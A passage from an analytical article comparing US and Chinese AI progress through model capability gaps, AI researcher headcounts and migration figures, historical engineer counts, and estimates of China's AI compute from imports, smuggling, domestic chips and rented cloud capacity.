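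A steady backward-looking gap can hide a growing gap in ability if the leader speeds up. The top American score on ECI was about 159 in April 2026 and 169 by October, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Moonshot's models had been gaining about 13.8 points a year. At that rate, Moonshot would go from K3's estimated 155.5 to 174 in November 2027, a year after Anthropic. This is a rough extrapolation, and a single large Chinese release could make it obsolete, but it shows how a country can stay "six months behind" while the forward-looking gap grows to a year.

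In hacking, the backward-looking gap had been shrinking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The newer open-weight models were four to five months behind on short tasks. On long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse.

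AISI warned that the narrower gap did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of trend on cyber tests, so matching it is much harder than matching the American models of February.

### What public releases hide

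Analysts date models by their release, but a developer may finish a model long before releasing it. If the delays differ between countries, the measured gap is wrong by the difference:

true gap = measured gap + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its partners did. The public got a model of similar ability, Fable 5, only in June. scaling01 suggests that longer safety testing could add about a month to the true American lead. Chinese release delays are harder to estimate, and if Chinese labs also hold models back, that extra month would shrink or disappear.

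An unreleased American model far above K3's level lengthens the forward-looking gap, because Chinese labs have further to go, but it doesn't change the backward-looking gap, which depends only on when an American model first reached K3's level. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, an online comment from before K3, put the American lead at under two months based on public releases and about six months after counting Anthropic's internal use of Mythos. Most of that increase seems to come from switching between the two kinds of gap. The backward-looking gap would grow by four months only if Anthropic had a model that matched the Chinese one four months before a public American model did.

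Ability scores also leave out what it costs to get the work done, and here the omission can flatter the United States. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Open-weight model | Cost per task | American model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

For work that both models can do, a customer could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 45 times for the price of running Opus 4.5 once. A country with cheap models that are half a year old might get more use out of AI than one with expensive new models. These are list prices, though, and a developer can sell below cost. The lower price also doesn't help with tasks the cheaper model can't solve.

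### Distillation

A developer can improve its model faster by distilling a stronger one or using the stronger one to grade its model's answers. Anthropic has reported several times that it traced such attempts on its models to Chinese labs. The analyst scaling01 looked for the effect and found that Chinese models had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. scaling01 doesn't consider this a good estimate of distillation's effect because there are other explanations, such as catching up being easier than leading because the leader has already shown which approaches work.

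The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking. This is plausible because a developer can copy only what the stronger model will produce, and the public versions of the American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. But K3 might also be weak at hacking because Moonshot did not train it for that.

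Whether to discount a distilled model depends on what we want to know. A hacker or programmer who uses K3 gets the same help however Moonshot trained it, so distillation is irrelevant to what China's models can do today. But distillation matters a great deal for predicting how those models would develop if American labs kept their best models private. Chinese progress might then slow, but a backward-looking gap would not show this straight away, because the next Chinese models could still learn from American models already public.

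## Counts of researchers and their movements

How well Chinese labs would do without American models to learn from depends partly on their staff. Several organisations count AI researchers by country and track where they move.

An analyst counting AI researchers first has to choose a population. Authors at a leading conference have proven research skills, but there are few of them. Online profiles cover far more people, who write the entries themselves and often update them late. Degree statistics exist for most countries, but they don't show whether a graduate works in AI.

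The analyst then assigns each person to a country. Birthplaces are seldom public, so many analysts use the country of a person's first degree as a substitute. Others use the employer. Suppose that ten researchers have these careers:

| Researchers | First degree | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | China | United States |
| 2 | China | China |
| 2 | United States | United States |
| 2 | India | United States |
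| 1 | France | Britain |

A count by first degree gives China five researchers and the United States two. A count by employer gives the United States seven and China two. If one of the three graduates of Chinese universities with an American employer works in Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, a count by location gives the United States six and China three. The count by first degree is evidence about each country's universities, while the count by employer shows whose organizations the researchers work for now.

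### The Global AI Talent Tracker

The best-known count comes from MacroPolo, a think tank run by the Paulson Institute, which promotes ties between the United States and China. MacroPolo randomly selected 175 of the 1,428 papers accepted at the 2019 NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, and looked up their 675 authors. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the study for the 2022 conference.

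| Share of sampled authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% |

As in the example of ten researchers, China led in counts by first degree and the United States led in counts by employer, so journalists could write accurate stories that seemed to disagree. OODA Loop quoted a press report that China had by some metrics become the biggest producer of AI talent, while The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) emphasised how much American companies rely on Chinese researchers.

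MacroPolo describes its sample as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, apparently because NeurIPS accepts about that share of papers. But researchers with accepted papers aren't necessarily the top 20% of the field, since many good researchers don't submit. NeurIPS also accepted 87% more papers in 2022 than in 2019, so the "top tier" had become much larger.

The threshold matters because China's share is larger in broader groups. In an earlier study of the 2018 conference, MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers did about 9% of the most elite work but about 25% of the work in a wider tier.

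America was probably not getting fewer Chinese researchers in 2022 than in 2019, although the table may suggest it was. In 2019, US institutions employed 59% of the sample, and 27% of their researchers had a first degree from China, so these Chinese graduates made up 16% of the whole sample. In 2022 the Chinese share at US institutions was 38%, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. US institutions then employed 42% of the sample, which again gives 16%. So Chinese graduates in America kept their share of a conference that had nearly doubled in size. But the total number of Chinese graduates grew even faster, and the proportion working in America fell from 56% to about 34% as China kept most of the additional ones.

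Part of China's gain among authors may also come from American labs publishing less.

### Did the researchers in America stay?

The 2019 sample included exactly 100 people who had a first degree from China and worked or studied at a US institution. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, found that six years later 87 were still at US institutions, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

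This is strong evidence against a mass return to China, at least among people who were already established in America. It also fits an older CSET finding that, through 2018, about nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in America stayed there for at least five years.

Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were in America in 2019, so their result doesn't cover younger researchers who never went there. They also classified institutions by headquarters location, so someone at an American company's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed at a US institution.

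A head count also gives all ten returnees the same weight. One of them was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and went back to found Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K3. Losing Yang probably mattered more to the competition between the two countries than losing several average members of the sample.

### Where DeepSeek's authors came from

Many Americans had assumed that a Chinese lab would need people with American experience to build a leading model. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for the Hoover Institution, tested this on the 223 people credited in DeepSeek's five papers from January 2024 to early 2025. They took career histories from OpenAlex, the free catalogue of research papers, and found affiliations for 201 people:

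| Affiliations | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only Chinese institutions, ever | 111 | 55% |
| A US institution at some point | 49 | 24% |
| A US institution in 2025 | 15 | 7% |

Of the 49 DeepSeek team members with American experience, 31 had only one year of it. DeepSeek built a strong model with a team that mostly had never worked or studied in America, so most of the team did not need American experience. Such experience may still have helped, because eight of the 28 core members with known affiliations had some, and a few people can bring back a lot of knowledge.

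Some of the records are suspicious. People who share a name are hard to tell apart in a catalogue. The supposed American employers of DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug companies Pfizer and Otsuka. The study lists one author, Minghua Zhang, as spending more than a decade at Stony Brook University, where a well-known climate scientist has the same name. It also records DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he described his core team as local.

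Mistakes like these would mostly add foreign jobs to the records of people who never had them, so the true share of entirely home-grown staff is probably above 55%. They are a bigger problem for the study's other finding that authors with American experience were the most accomplished. If OpenAlex merges two people into one profile, that profile gains an extra employer and extra citations. Merged profiles would therefore make American experience appear linked to greater accomplishment.

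Zegart and Johnston also argued that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than news reports had suggested. They compared DeepSeek's 31 core members, who had a median of 501 citations, with all 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1 model, who had a median of 338. But this compares one company's core team with the other's full list. The median for all of DeepSeek's authors was 249, below OpenAI's. The full lists also include people who aren't researchers, such as the 30 data annotators and 17 business and compliance staff credited in DeepSeek's V3 paper.

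Johnston and Zegart raised the number of people with any American affiliation to 80 in an update, *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*. They also found that the median author's citations had risen from 249 to 681, partly because other researchers had cited DeepSeek's 2025 work. A citation count taken after a company succeeds is therefore a poor guide to how strong its staff looked beforehand.

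The update reports that 70.3% of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up in China, whereas Sheehan and Zhuang found that only 10% had gone back. The figures differ because the studies chose their people differently. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers in America and checked who left. Zegart and Johnston started with people who had worked on a Chinese company's models, most of whom would naturally be in China. Their conclusion that America fails to keep the Chinese researchers it trains doesn't follow from this sample. A study of Chinese graduates at OpenAI would find that nearly all had stayed in America, which would be equally uninformative.

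### The 89% fall in migration to America

In 2026 Stanford HAI reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped 89% since 2017. Readers have disagreed about a second figure in the same finding. The Next Web (2026) wrote that 80% of the decline had happened in the last year. In its list of main findings, Stanford HAI describes "an 80% decline in the last year alone", which means that the number fell *by* 80% in that year. The two versions imply different histories if we set the 2017 level at 100:

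| Version | 2017 | One year before the end | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell by 80% in the last year | 100 | 55 | 11 |
| 80% of the fall came in the last year | 100 | 82 | 11 |

On Stanford HAI's version, about half of the total fall came in the last year.

It is less clear what fell. Migration statistics can describe three quantities:

- Inflow is the number of people who arrive.
- Net flow is the number who arrive minus the number who leave.
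- The stock is the number of people in the country at a given time.

Stanford HAI's phrase "moving to the United States" describes inflow, but the only migration series in its research chapter is net flow, which fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The 89% probably refers to net flow.

Net flow can fall sharply even when arrivals don't. If 1,000 researchers move to America in one year and 700 leave, the net flow is 300. If 1,000 arrive and 974 leave the next year, the net flow is 26, a drop of 91%. Policymakers would need to know whether arrivals had fallen or departures had risen, because making visas easier to get won't help much if the problem is that people are leaving.

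If the 89% does refer to net flow, the 2017 level was about 236, since 26 is 11% of that, and net flow then rose by more than a third to its 2022 peak. The fall came entirely after 2022, although "down 89% since 2017" suggests a longer decline.

The stock can stay large throughout, because:

stock next year = stock now + net flow + new researchers trained at home − people who leave the field

In 2025 the dataset included 220,520 authors and inventors in the United States. The net flow figures are 12-month averages, so they may be people per month. If so, even at the 2022 peak the country gained only about 3,900 people a year from abroad, less than 2% of the 2025 total, and in 2025 it was still gaining about 300 a year.

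The figures come from Zeki, a British data company that identifies people from their published research, datasets and models and follows their careers through public sources. Zeki's data for the AI Index covers 21 countries but not China, so it can't show whether the United States has more AI researchers than China. In Stanford's own summary of the findings, Lynch wrote that the United States has the most AI researchers "of any country by far" but didn't mention that the data leaves out China. ThePrint (2026) did mention this when reporting that India ranked second. The data may also miss some departures, because researchers who go home to China leave the countries that Zeki covers.

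Late updates to online profiles are another problem. When Zeki has no recent information about someone, it assumes they still live in their last known country. Moves in the latest year are therefore the most likely to be missing, which would push net flow towards zero. Averaging over 12 months smooths the line but can't add moves that nobody has recorded yet.

An earlier estimate of the American net inflow may have been too low. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025) reported that the inflow had already reached zero in Zeki's previous analysis. But if the net flow of 26 in 2025 followed an 80% fall, it was about 130 the year before. Later profile updates may have revealed arrivals that Zeki had missed. The two analyses may also cover different people, since Zeki Data (2025) based the earlier one on 800,000 people and the AI Index used 658,000.

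Other evidence suggests that part of the slowdown is real. The consultancy BCG also found a drop in the inflow of AI workers and attributed it to weaker hiring and less migration worldwide, starting before the recent changes in American policy. In MacroPolo's samples, the share of top researchers working outside their home country fell from 55% in 2019 to 42% in 2022. Zeki's finding of a slowdown is therefore believable, but no one should rely on the 80% figure until there has been another year or two of profile updates.

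Different definitions of an AI worker also produce very different totals. BCG (2025) counted 488,000 AI workers in the United States, more than twice Zeki's figure, and a net inflow of 32,000 over three years. For Germany, Zeki counted 48,520 people, while the Berlin think tank Interface counted a little over 17,000, mainly from LinkedIn profiles. Science|Business reported that Interface's data showed France losing 45% of its AI workforce in one year, but warned that some of these swings could come from the method. The warning is probably right, because a real loss of that size would have severely depleted French laboratories.

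### Soviet engineers

Governments made similar mistakes with head counts long before AI. In the 1950s, Americans often heard that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many engineers as the United States. The figures came largely from Nicholas DeWitt, a Soviet-born researcher at Harvard, whose *Soviet Professional Manpower* appeared in 1955. *The Physics of Spin* (2006), by the historian David Kaiser, traces how people used these figures.

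DeWitt's ratio had a factual basis. In the mid-1950s, Soviet institutes produced more than 50,000 engineering graduates a year, and American colleges a little over 20,000. But about a third of Soviet students in higher education studied by correspondence, and many Soviet engineering degrees covered a single narrow speciality. DeWitt discussed such differences at length and warned against simple comparisons.

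The choice of year also made the ratio look worse for America. The United States awarded about 52,000 engineering degrees in 1950, when war veterans filled the colleges. By the middle of the decade the veterans had graduated, so the comparison set a rising Soviet total against an American low point.

Kaiser describes how politicians, journalists and physicists repeated the ratio without the warnings. Physicists had good reason to like it because it supported their requests for money and students. The argument became very effective after Sputnik, and in 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion for education. American universities quickly expanded their physics departments, and Kaiser has compared the boom to a financial bubble. By 1971, 1,053 physicists registered with one job placement service were competing for 53 jobs.

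The ratio showed that the Soviet government was putting a large share of its students into technical work, but it was a poor predictor of technological strength. The Soviet Union kept training more engineers than the United States for decades and still fell far behind in computing.

### 600,000 Chinese engineers

In 2005, *Fortune* magazine and the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, both said that China had produced 600,000 engineering graduates the previous year, compared with 70,000 in the United States. Gary Gereffi and Vivek Wadhwa of Duke University and their students checked these figures in *Framing the Engineering Outsourcing Debate* (2005).

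They found that the Chinese figure included people with two- or three-year qualifications, closer to an American associate degree than to a bachelor's degree. It also included computer science and information technology, while the American figure left out both of these shorter degrees and computing. Chinese provinces didn't use a common definition of an engineer either, so some of the graduates may have been mechanics or technicians. When the Duke team counted the same fields and types of degree in both countries, China's lead shrank:

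| Graduates in 2004 | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely quoted figures | 600,000 | 70,000 | 8.6 |
| Bachelor's degrees only | 351,537 | 137,437 | 2.6 |
| Bachelor's and shorter degrees | 644,106 | 222,335 | 2.9 |

Most of the error was in the American figure. The Chinese figure of 600,000 was roughly right if all types of degree were included, but the American figure counted the same way was three times the one people quoted. The National Academies later corrected their comparison.

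After the correction, China still had a large lead over America in the number of new engineers. But its population was more than four times as large, so it had fewer new engineers per person.

### What a head count leaves out

The engineer counts failed mainly because they treated people who weren't comparable as equal. Even a careful count of AI researchers has this problem, because a small number of them build the leading models. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 148 people for research and engineering, which is less than 0.1% of the number of AI authors and inventors Zeki found in the United States. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 42 of the 95 notable models Stanford HAI initially counted for 2025. A country could therefore gain 10,000 competent AI researchers without getting closer to the frontier, or fall behind because 100 people left one lab.

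Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Two teams of equal size and talent will learn at different speeds if one can run ten times as many experiments, but a headcount would not show the difference. Sheehan and Zhuang list access to advanced chips as a major American advantage alongside the country's researchers.

Conference samples also miss industry researchers who don't publish. Profile data may find them, but only if they describe their work online.

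AI models now do some of the research themselves. An OpenAI model has produced 722 mathematics manuscripts, which would rank a person among the most productive mathematicians alive, but no talent count includes it. As models do more of the work, what researchers can achieve depends increasingly on which models they can use and how much compute is available to run them.

A falling head count could even be a sign of progress. Stanford HAI reports that employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20% from 2024, and studies have found that AI makes workers in this field more productive. Other causes, such as weak hiring, may explain much of the decline. But if AI is replacing some of these developers, a country could have fewer of them and still produce more software.

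## Compute estimates

Compute limits how many ideas researchers can test and how many people can use the models that result. It also looks easier to count than talent, because chips are physical objects that companies make, sell and install. For China, the total is a sum of five terms:

compute available = legal imports + smuggled chips + chips made in China + capacity rented abroad − retired chips

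Nobody has a complete record of any country's AI compute. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, so people who trade in those chips there have good reason to hide them.

### One unit for many chips

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that came out in 2022.

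H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed)

"8-bit" refers to how precisely the chip stores each number. AI models tolerate low precision, and chips calculate faster with it.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, shows where H100-equivalents fail as a unit. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the export controls. Each has only 15% of an H100's speed, so together they count as 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has very fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at inference (running a finished model). If each H20 counted as one H100, China's total would rise by about 1.3 million, or 45%. That higher total can't be compared with the existing American one, which would also change under a unit designed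 for inference.

How fast the world's compute seems to grow also depends on the unit. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

### Adding up China's chips

ChinaTalk's estimate runs to roughly the end of 2025. The low and high columns are the bounds of a 90% confidence range for each term.

| Thousand H100-equivalents | Low | Central | High |
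|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395 | 460 | 570 |
| Smuggled chips | 194 | 452 | 1,345 |
| Chips made in China | 560 | 904 | 1,100 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 600 | 1,026 | 1,800 |
| Sum | 1,749 | 2,842 | 4,815 |

**Legal imports** are the most reliable term, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and their filings show much of what they sold to China. The term has barely grown since. The US government cleared Nvidia's more advanced H200 for sale, but Chinese customs agents received instructions to block it, and Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China by April 2026, according to AI Central. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still described successful shipments as highly uncertain. The market research firm expected Chinese designs to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market that year. A high domestic share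 is not enough to show strength, because a country that blocked all imports and made one chip would have a share of 100%.

**Smuggled chips** are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates them in two ways. One follows chips out of legitimate supply chains:

smuggled chips ≈ chips allegedly diverted × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

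Epoch AI's list of alleged cases adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up nearly 90% of it. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, although the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's inspections accounted for about 86,000, but the missing chips are not necessarily in China.

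The last term in the formula matters most. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, with a central value of 25%, which it based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Each known chip therefore stands for ten chips at a 10% detection rate and 1.25 at 80%. This method gives a central estimate of 530,000.

The other method multiplies the number of black-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters in 2024 found between 70 and 100 sellers. Epoch AI allowed for 38 to 150 that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and got about 700,000. Combining the two methods gives 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

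ChinaTalk's lower figure of 452,000 is well within that range, but it is fragile. Its simulation's estimate of smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public. Customs records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

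**Chips made in China** come mostly from Huawei, whose Ascend chips account for 78% of ChinaTalk's domestic total. The counts rely on company reports, so the number of chips is fairly certain, but how well they work is less certain. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projected that Huawei would make about 1.5 million chips in 2026. Its new Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100, so 1.5 million of them would equal about 750,000 H100s. Huawei could therefore add almost as much computing power in one year as all Chinese chipmakers had produced before.

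Huawei would make only about 4% as much compute as Nvidia, which sells four times as many chips, each about seven times as fast. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed higher Huawei production, at two million chips in 2026, and also put its compute at about 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI thinks the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

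**Capacity rented abroad** is the largest and most uncertain term. Chinese companies can generally rent advanced chips in other countries legally, and cloud companies don't disclose their customers. ChinaTalk added up known projects, such as a cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, then multiplied the total to account for projects that nobody has found. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives an upper limit, estimating that about nine million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 are available for anyone to rent. That limit is nine times ChinaTalk's central figure, so it rules out very little.

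Forecasts for this term also differ. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, forecasts that China's access to foreign clouds will grow from one million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2027 figure alone would match ChinaTalk's central total for all sources. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts much slower growth, with the overseas data center space that Chinese companies lease doubling between 2026 and 2029. But this forecast excludes the hundreds of thousands of chips that Chinese companies rent directly from Western clouds.

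ChinaTalk's total includes every chip ever sold to China, even those that have burned out. This makes little difference, because the chips that China bought legally before the controls tightened in October 2023 are worth about 218,000 H100-equivalents, and the total would fall by only 8% if all of them had failed. Old chips make up a small share of the total because the stock grows so fast. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates worldwide growth at about 3.3-fold a year, so chips from before 2024 would be only about 9% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

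### How uncertain is the total?

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, which runs from the sum of all the low values to the sum of all the high ones. That range is probably too wide. Each of the four terms has about a 5% chance of falling below its low value, so if the errors are independent, the chance that all four do is 0.05⁴, or about six in a million. Errors in different terms usually partly cancel out, and a rough calculation that allows for this gives 2.2 to 4.0 million.

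The errors may not be independent. If Huawei's chips perform worse than their specifications, Chinese companies have more reason to smuggle chips and rent computing power, so a low value for one term would make high values for others more likely. This would narrow the range further, but an error in the method shared by several terms would widen it.

Smuggling and renting cause most of the uncertainty. Perfect knowledge of legal imports would barely narrow the range at all.

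ChinaTalk published a second estimate, which worked backwards from how much compute China would need to train and serve its models. It also came to about 2.8 million, and the two analysts compared results only after finishing. The agreement is encouraging, but the ranges are so wide that such a close match must be partly luck.

A reader of the article pointed to another possible check, a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second, and an H100 manages about one at 16-bit precision. If the official meant 16-bit operations, China had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside the country. If the official meant 8-bit operations, it had half as many.

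### Whose chips are they?

If Oracle owns a chip in Malaysia and ByteDance rents it, the chip is American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by user. All three ways of counting are reasonable, but they give different national totals. Epoch AI's ownership data counts rented chips as the cloud company's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so two of the strongest AI developers would rank very low by ownership.

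The size of the American lead over China depends on whether China's rented capacity is counted. If the United States had 72% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI estimates by location, it had 14.4 million. China had about 1.8 million within its borders, so the ratio was eight to one. Adding China's rented capacity reduces the ratio to about five to one. With ChinaTalk's low and high totals, it could be between eight to one and three to one.

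Most published ratios are near the top of this range. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency, put the American advantage at about seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put it at nine to one. Both are well above the ratio of five to one that comes from counting the chips China rents abroad as Chinese. Agreement between such figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because analysts borrow one another's data. ChinaTalk, for instance, took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI.

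The compute ratio between competing labs can differ from the national ratio. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, much less than the national ratio of nine to one.

A lab can't train a model on chips that belong to its rivals. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI between 5% and 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. A government could change this by pooling chips. In a scenario from the same group, China combines two thirds of its compute in one national project, which would have 10% of the world's compute, as much as the high estimate for OpenAI. A national total therefore shows what a country could do if its companies shared their chips, as well as what they do now.

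Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to compute. Parrack suggests that 3.5 times the compute might make research 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of the increase in compute. By that rule, a lab needs four times the compute to work twice as fast.

### From peak speed to useful work

An H100-equivalent measures what a chip could do if it never had to wait. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that a lab actually uses:

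useful compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the connections between them matter. Nvidia links 72 chips in a rack so that any chip can talk to any other at full speed. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking far more of them, and it plans systems of 8,192 chips. Somala and Bye explain that full-speed connections among thousands of chips would be too costly, so in Huawei's design distant chips exchange data more slowly than near ones.

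Software matters too, because it divides the work among the chips. When Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* warned that the comparison used rated speed and might not reflect real performance. Another problem is that Nvidia won't service smuggled chips.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use rented chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel between China and a foreign data center. A reader replied that distance shouldn't be much of a barrier to training and that rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad were probably a bigger one. The reader seems right about distance. During training, most traffic runs between chips in the same building, and engineers in Beijing mainly need to send instructions and receive results. If so, rented chips, the largest term in ChinaTalk's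 estimate, are more useful to China than the article suggests.

### Buildings, servers and supercomputers

Because chips are hard to count, many comparisons use something easier:

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 5,427 | Over 1,000 | About 5 |
| Installed servers | 33.4 million | 21.2 million | 1.6 |
| Data center electricity, 2024 | 184–231 TWh | 140 TWh | 1.3–1.7 |
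| Data center power capacity, 2026 | 56 GW | 24 GW | 2.3 |
| AI compute by location | 72% of world | About 10% | About 7 |

The server figures come from MUFG, the electricity figures from ARI's *The Weakest Link*, and the power capacity and the Chinese data center count from Everlyn and colleagues. Most of these measures greatly understate the American lead in AI chips. A data center full of the ordinary servers that run shops, banks and video sites uses a lot of electricity but can't train AI models. Chinese AI chips also need more power for the same work, so a gigawatt supports less AI compute in China.

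The count of data centers is the worst of these measures. SemiAnalysis tracks a little over 5,000 facilities in the whole world outside China, so the widely quoted figure of 5,427 for the United States alone must use a different definition. This measure also counts every site equally, however much compute it has. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest by AI compute, but *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and public documents that it has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee.

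Capacity figures for China are unreliable. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. They also found that China has both many empty data centers and a shortage of AI capacity. The empty space is largely left over from an industry built to serve many small customers, so a high vacancy rate doesn't show that China has spare AI compute.

Databases of AI clusters, which are large groups of linked chips, measure the relevant quantity, computing power, but are incomplete. The website *US vs China* compares 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States with 110,000 in China, using Epoch AI's cluster data from March 2025. The data cover 10% to 20% of the world's total, so the ratio is accurate only if coverage is equal in both countries. If they covered 20% of American computing power and 10% of Chinese, the true ratio would be about four to one instead of eight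 to one. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in such data as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China is secretive about its computing infrastructure.

These figures also become outdated quickly. In June 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. With compute growing 3.3-fold a year, nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute in June 2026 would have been added after May 2025, so the figure would not include it.

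The TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, can mislead because entry is voluntary. It contained 226 Chinese machines and 114 American ones in June 2020, but only 47 Chinese machines five years later, because Chinese operators had largely stopped submitting new ones. Outside experts believe some of the missing machines were among the fastest in the world. AI companies also rarely enter their largest clusters. Even a complete list would be a poor guide to AI, because it ranks machines on the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use for simulations.

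### Checking the compute behind DeepSeek-V3

The compute used to train one model is easier to estimate than a national total, and there are two ways to do it. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or word fragment in the training text. Making a prediction takes two of these, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four.

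The other starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a good test because the company published the figures for both. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it activates only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The first formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

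DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this training, on Nvidia H800s. At its 16-bit peak an H800 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the chips could have done at most:

2.664 million × 3,600 seconds × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The two results agree if utilisation was about 35%, which is normal for a large training run. V3 did most of its arithmetic in 8-bit, where the chip's peak is twice as high, so the same run used only about 17% of the 8-bit peak. Interpreting a utilisation figure therefore requires knowing the precision of the peak used to calculate it.

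The check can catch mistakes such as using all 671 billion parameters, which would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over six times what the chips could have done at their 16-bit peak. It also makes it unlikely that DeepSeek hid most of the hardware behind this run. If DeepSeek had used four times the chip-hours it reported, utilisation would have been under 9%, very poor for such skilled engineers. But the check isn't fully independent, because it relies on DeepSeek's own figures for tokens and chip-hours. Anyone can count V3's parameters, since the model is open-weight.

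### The $5.6 million model

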